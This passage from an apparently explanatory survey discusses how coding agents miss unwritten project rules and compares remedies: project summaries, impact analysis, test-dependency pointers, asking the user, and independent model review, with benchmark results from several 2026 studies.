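One approach is to separate exploring from editing. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first made 500 familiar bug reports harder to solve without changing what the programs do, by routing imports through chains of extra files, hiding the real file among near-copies, and moving constants into separate data files. The average share of bugs solved by eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, even though the models opened 13 files per attempt instead of five.

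On a second set of tasks built from the altered projects, giving GPT-5 a short summary of the project's structure raised its success at repairing a broken chain of imports from 11% to 82%. The researchers, who knew the answer, supplied that summary. In the version an agent could use in practice, the agent explores the project and writes its own summary, then starts again with the summary and makes the edit. All four models tested this way improved on all four types of task, though they also did extra work that the ordinary agent didn't do.

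The summary covers relevant files, likely places to edit and dependencies between files. For the tax correction, it might well list the migration, which defines the table, but it is less certain to include the comment. The explorer subagent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also passes on only a summary, so it carries the same risk. An instruction to copy warnings word for word would be an easy precaution, but it is untested.

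Giving an agent more steps helps only up to a point. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found that answers about a repository improved as an agent explored more, but 30 rounds gave almost the same results as 20.

Several searches could cover more than one long search if they miss different things. Aliabadi's Sonnet 5.5 audits each found half of the outdated statements, and three together found 64%. Three independent audits would have found 87% if every statement were equally easy to find. All nine of Aliabadi's audits, by three related models, missed the same 12 of the 47 statements. These studies include no comparable test for rules about code, or for explorers that start from different files.

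Impact analysis gives the agent a list of what a change may affect. One version uses the project's history to find pairs of files that have often changed in the same commit, and treats an edit to one as a reason to check the other. This could link files that share no names, but an old migration rarely changes again, so at best the history would show that it was committed together with billing/models.py.

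*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) instead uses the links between code and tests to tell the agent which tests a change could break. With two small open models, this reduced the rate at which agents broke working tests from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the agents to write tests first, without saying which tests were at risk, raised the rate to 9.94%. For these models, a specific pointer worked better than general advice to be careful. But the tool finds only what a test covers, so it wouldn't have found the ledger rule.

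Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) recommends a much simpler approach. It advises users who are new to part of a project to say so and ask the agent for a "blind spot pass", a search for things they don't know to ask about. It also suggests having the agent note every deviation from the plan. The guide is a vendor's advice about its own product, and it gives examples but no test. The idea is reasonable, since a developer who asks what could go wrong with changing ledger rows gives the agent the query it lacked. However, the user must suspect a gap even if the agent doesn't. The one-sentence policy reminder in Yang and colleagues' experiment had a weak effect, which is a reason not to expect too much from general prompts.

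### Asking a person, and having someone else check

An agent can learn by asking the user about a rule that nobody wrote down, which it could not find by reading. If the agent explains what it is about to do when it asks, the user can also correct a misreading. Anthropic's guide suggests that the agent interview the user one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the design.

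It is hard to get the agent to ask the right question. Agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked about a missing constraint, and the study could only estimate how much an answer would have helped. A team could instead require a fixed question before certain actions, such as "I am about to change 37 existing rows in ledger_entries; is that allowed?", so that the agent wouldn't need to suspect a problem. Each question would be an interruption, and the developer who requested the correction might simply answer yes, so it would be better to ask the accountant.

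Independent review doesn't require the agent to suspect that it missed a constraint, but the reviewer can miss the same one. Sharma's third group of agents provides the only controlled test here. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each patch with AGENTS.md and sent back comments, for up to five rounds. The agents fixed 52.3% of the bugs, compared with 53.0% without a reviewer, and used all five rounds in 28% of the tasks. The comments took an average of 134 seconds per task to produce, compared with 28 seconds for ContextCov's automatic checks.

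Sharma also reports that only 50.3% of the reviewed patches were free of violations, a lower share than without review. That figure is doubtful because the paper gives the same numbers, 151 clean patches and 1.01 violations per patch, for both the automatic checks and the reviewing model's own verdicts. Two such different measures are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one result may have ended up in both places. The bug-fixing result still shows that this reviewer didn't help the agents pass more tests.

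The reviewer at least had the rules. Yu and colleagues' agents also had them when they revised their finished patches, but violations fell only slightly. A reviewer who receives only the patch is in a weaker position, like the five AI reviewers at SAM who examined the script and never looked at the other tables. For the tax correction, a reviewer would have to start from the table instead, by finding the file that created ledger_entries, reading it in full, and checking how the project made earlier corrections. That takes a few minutes at most, and a team can require it for every change to live data, even when no one suspects a problem.
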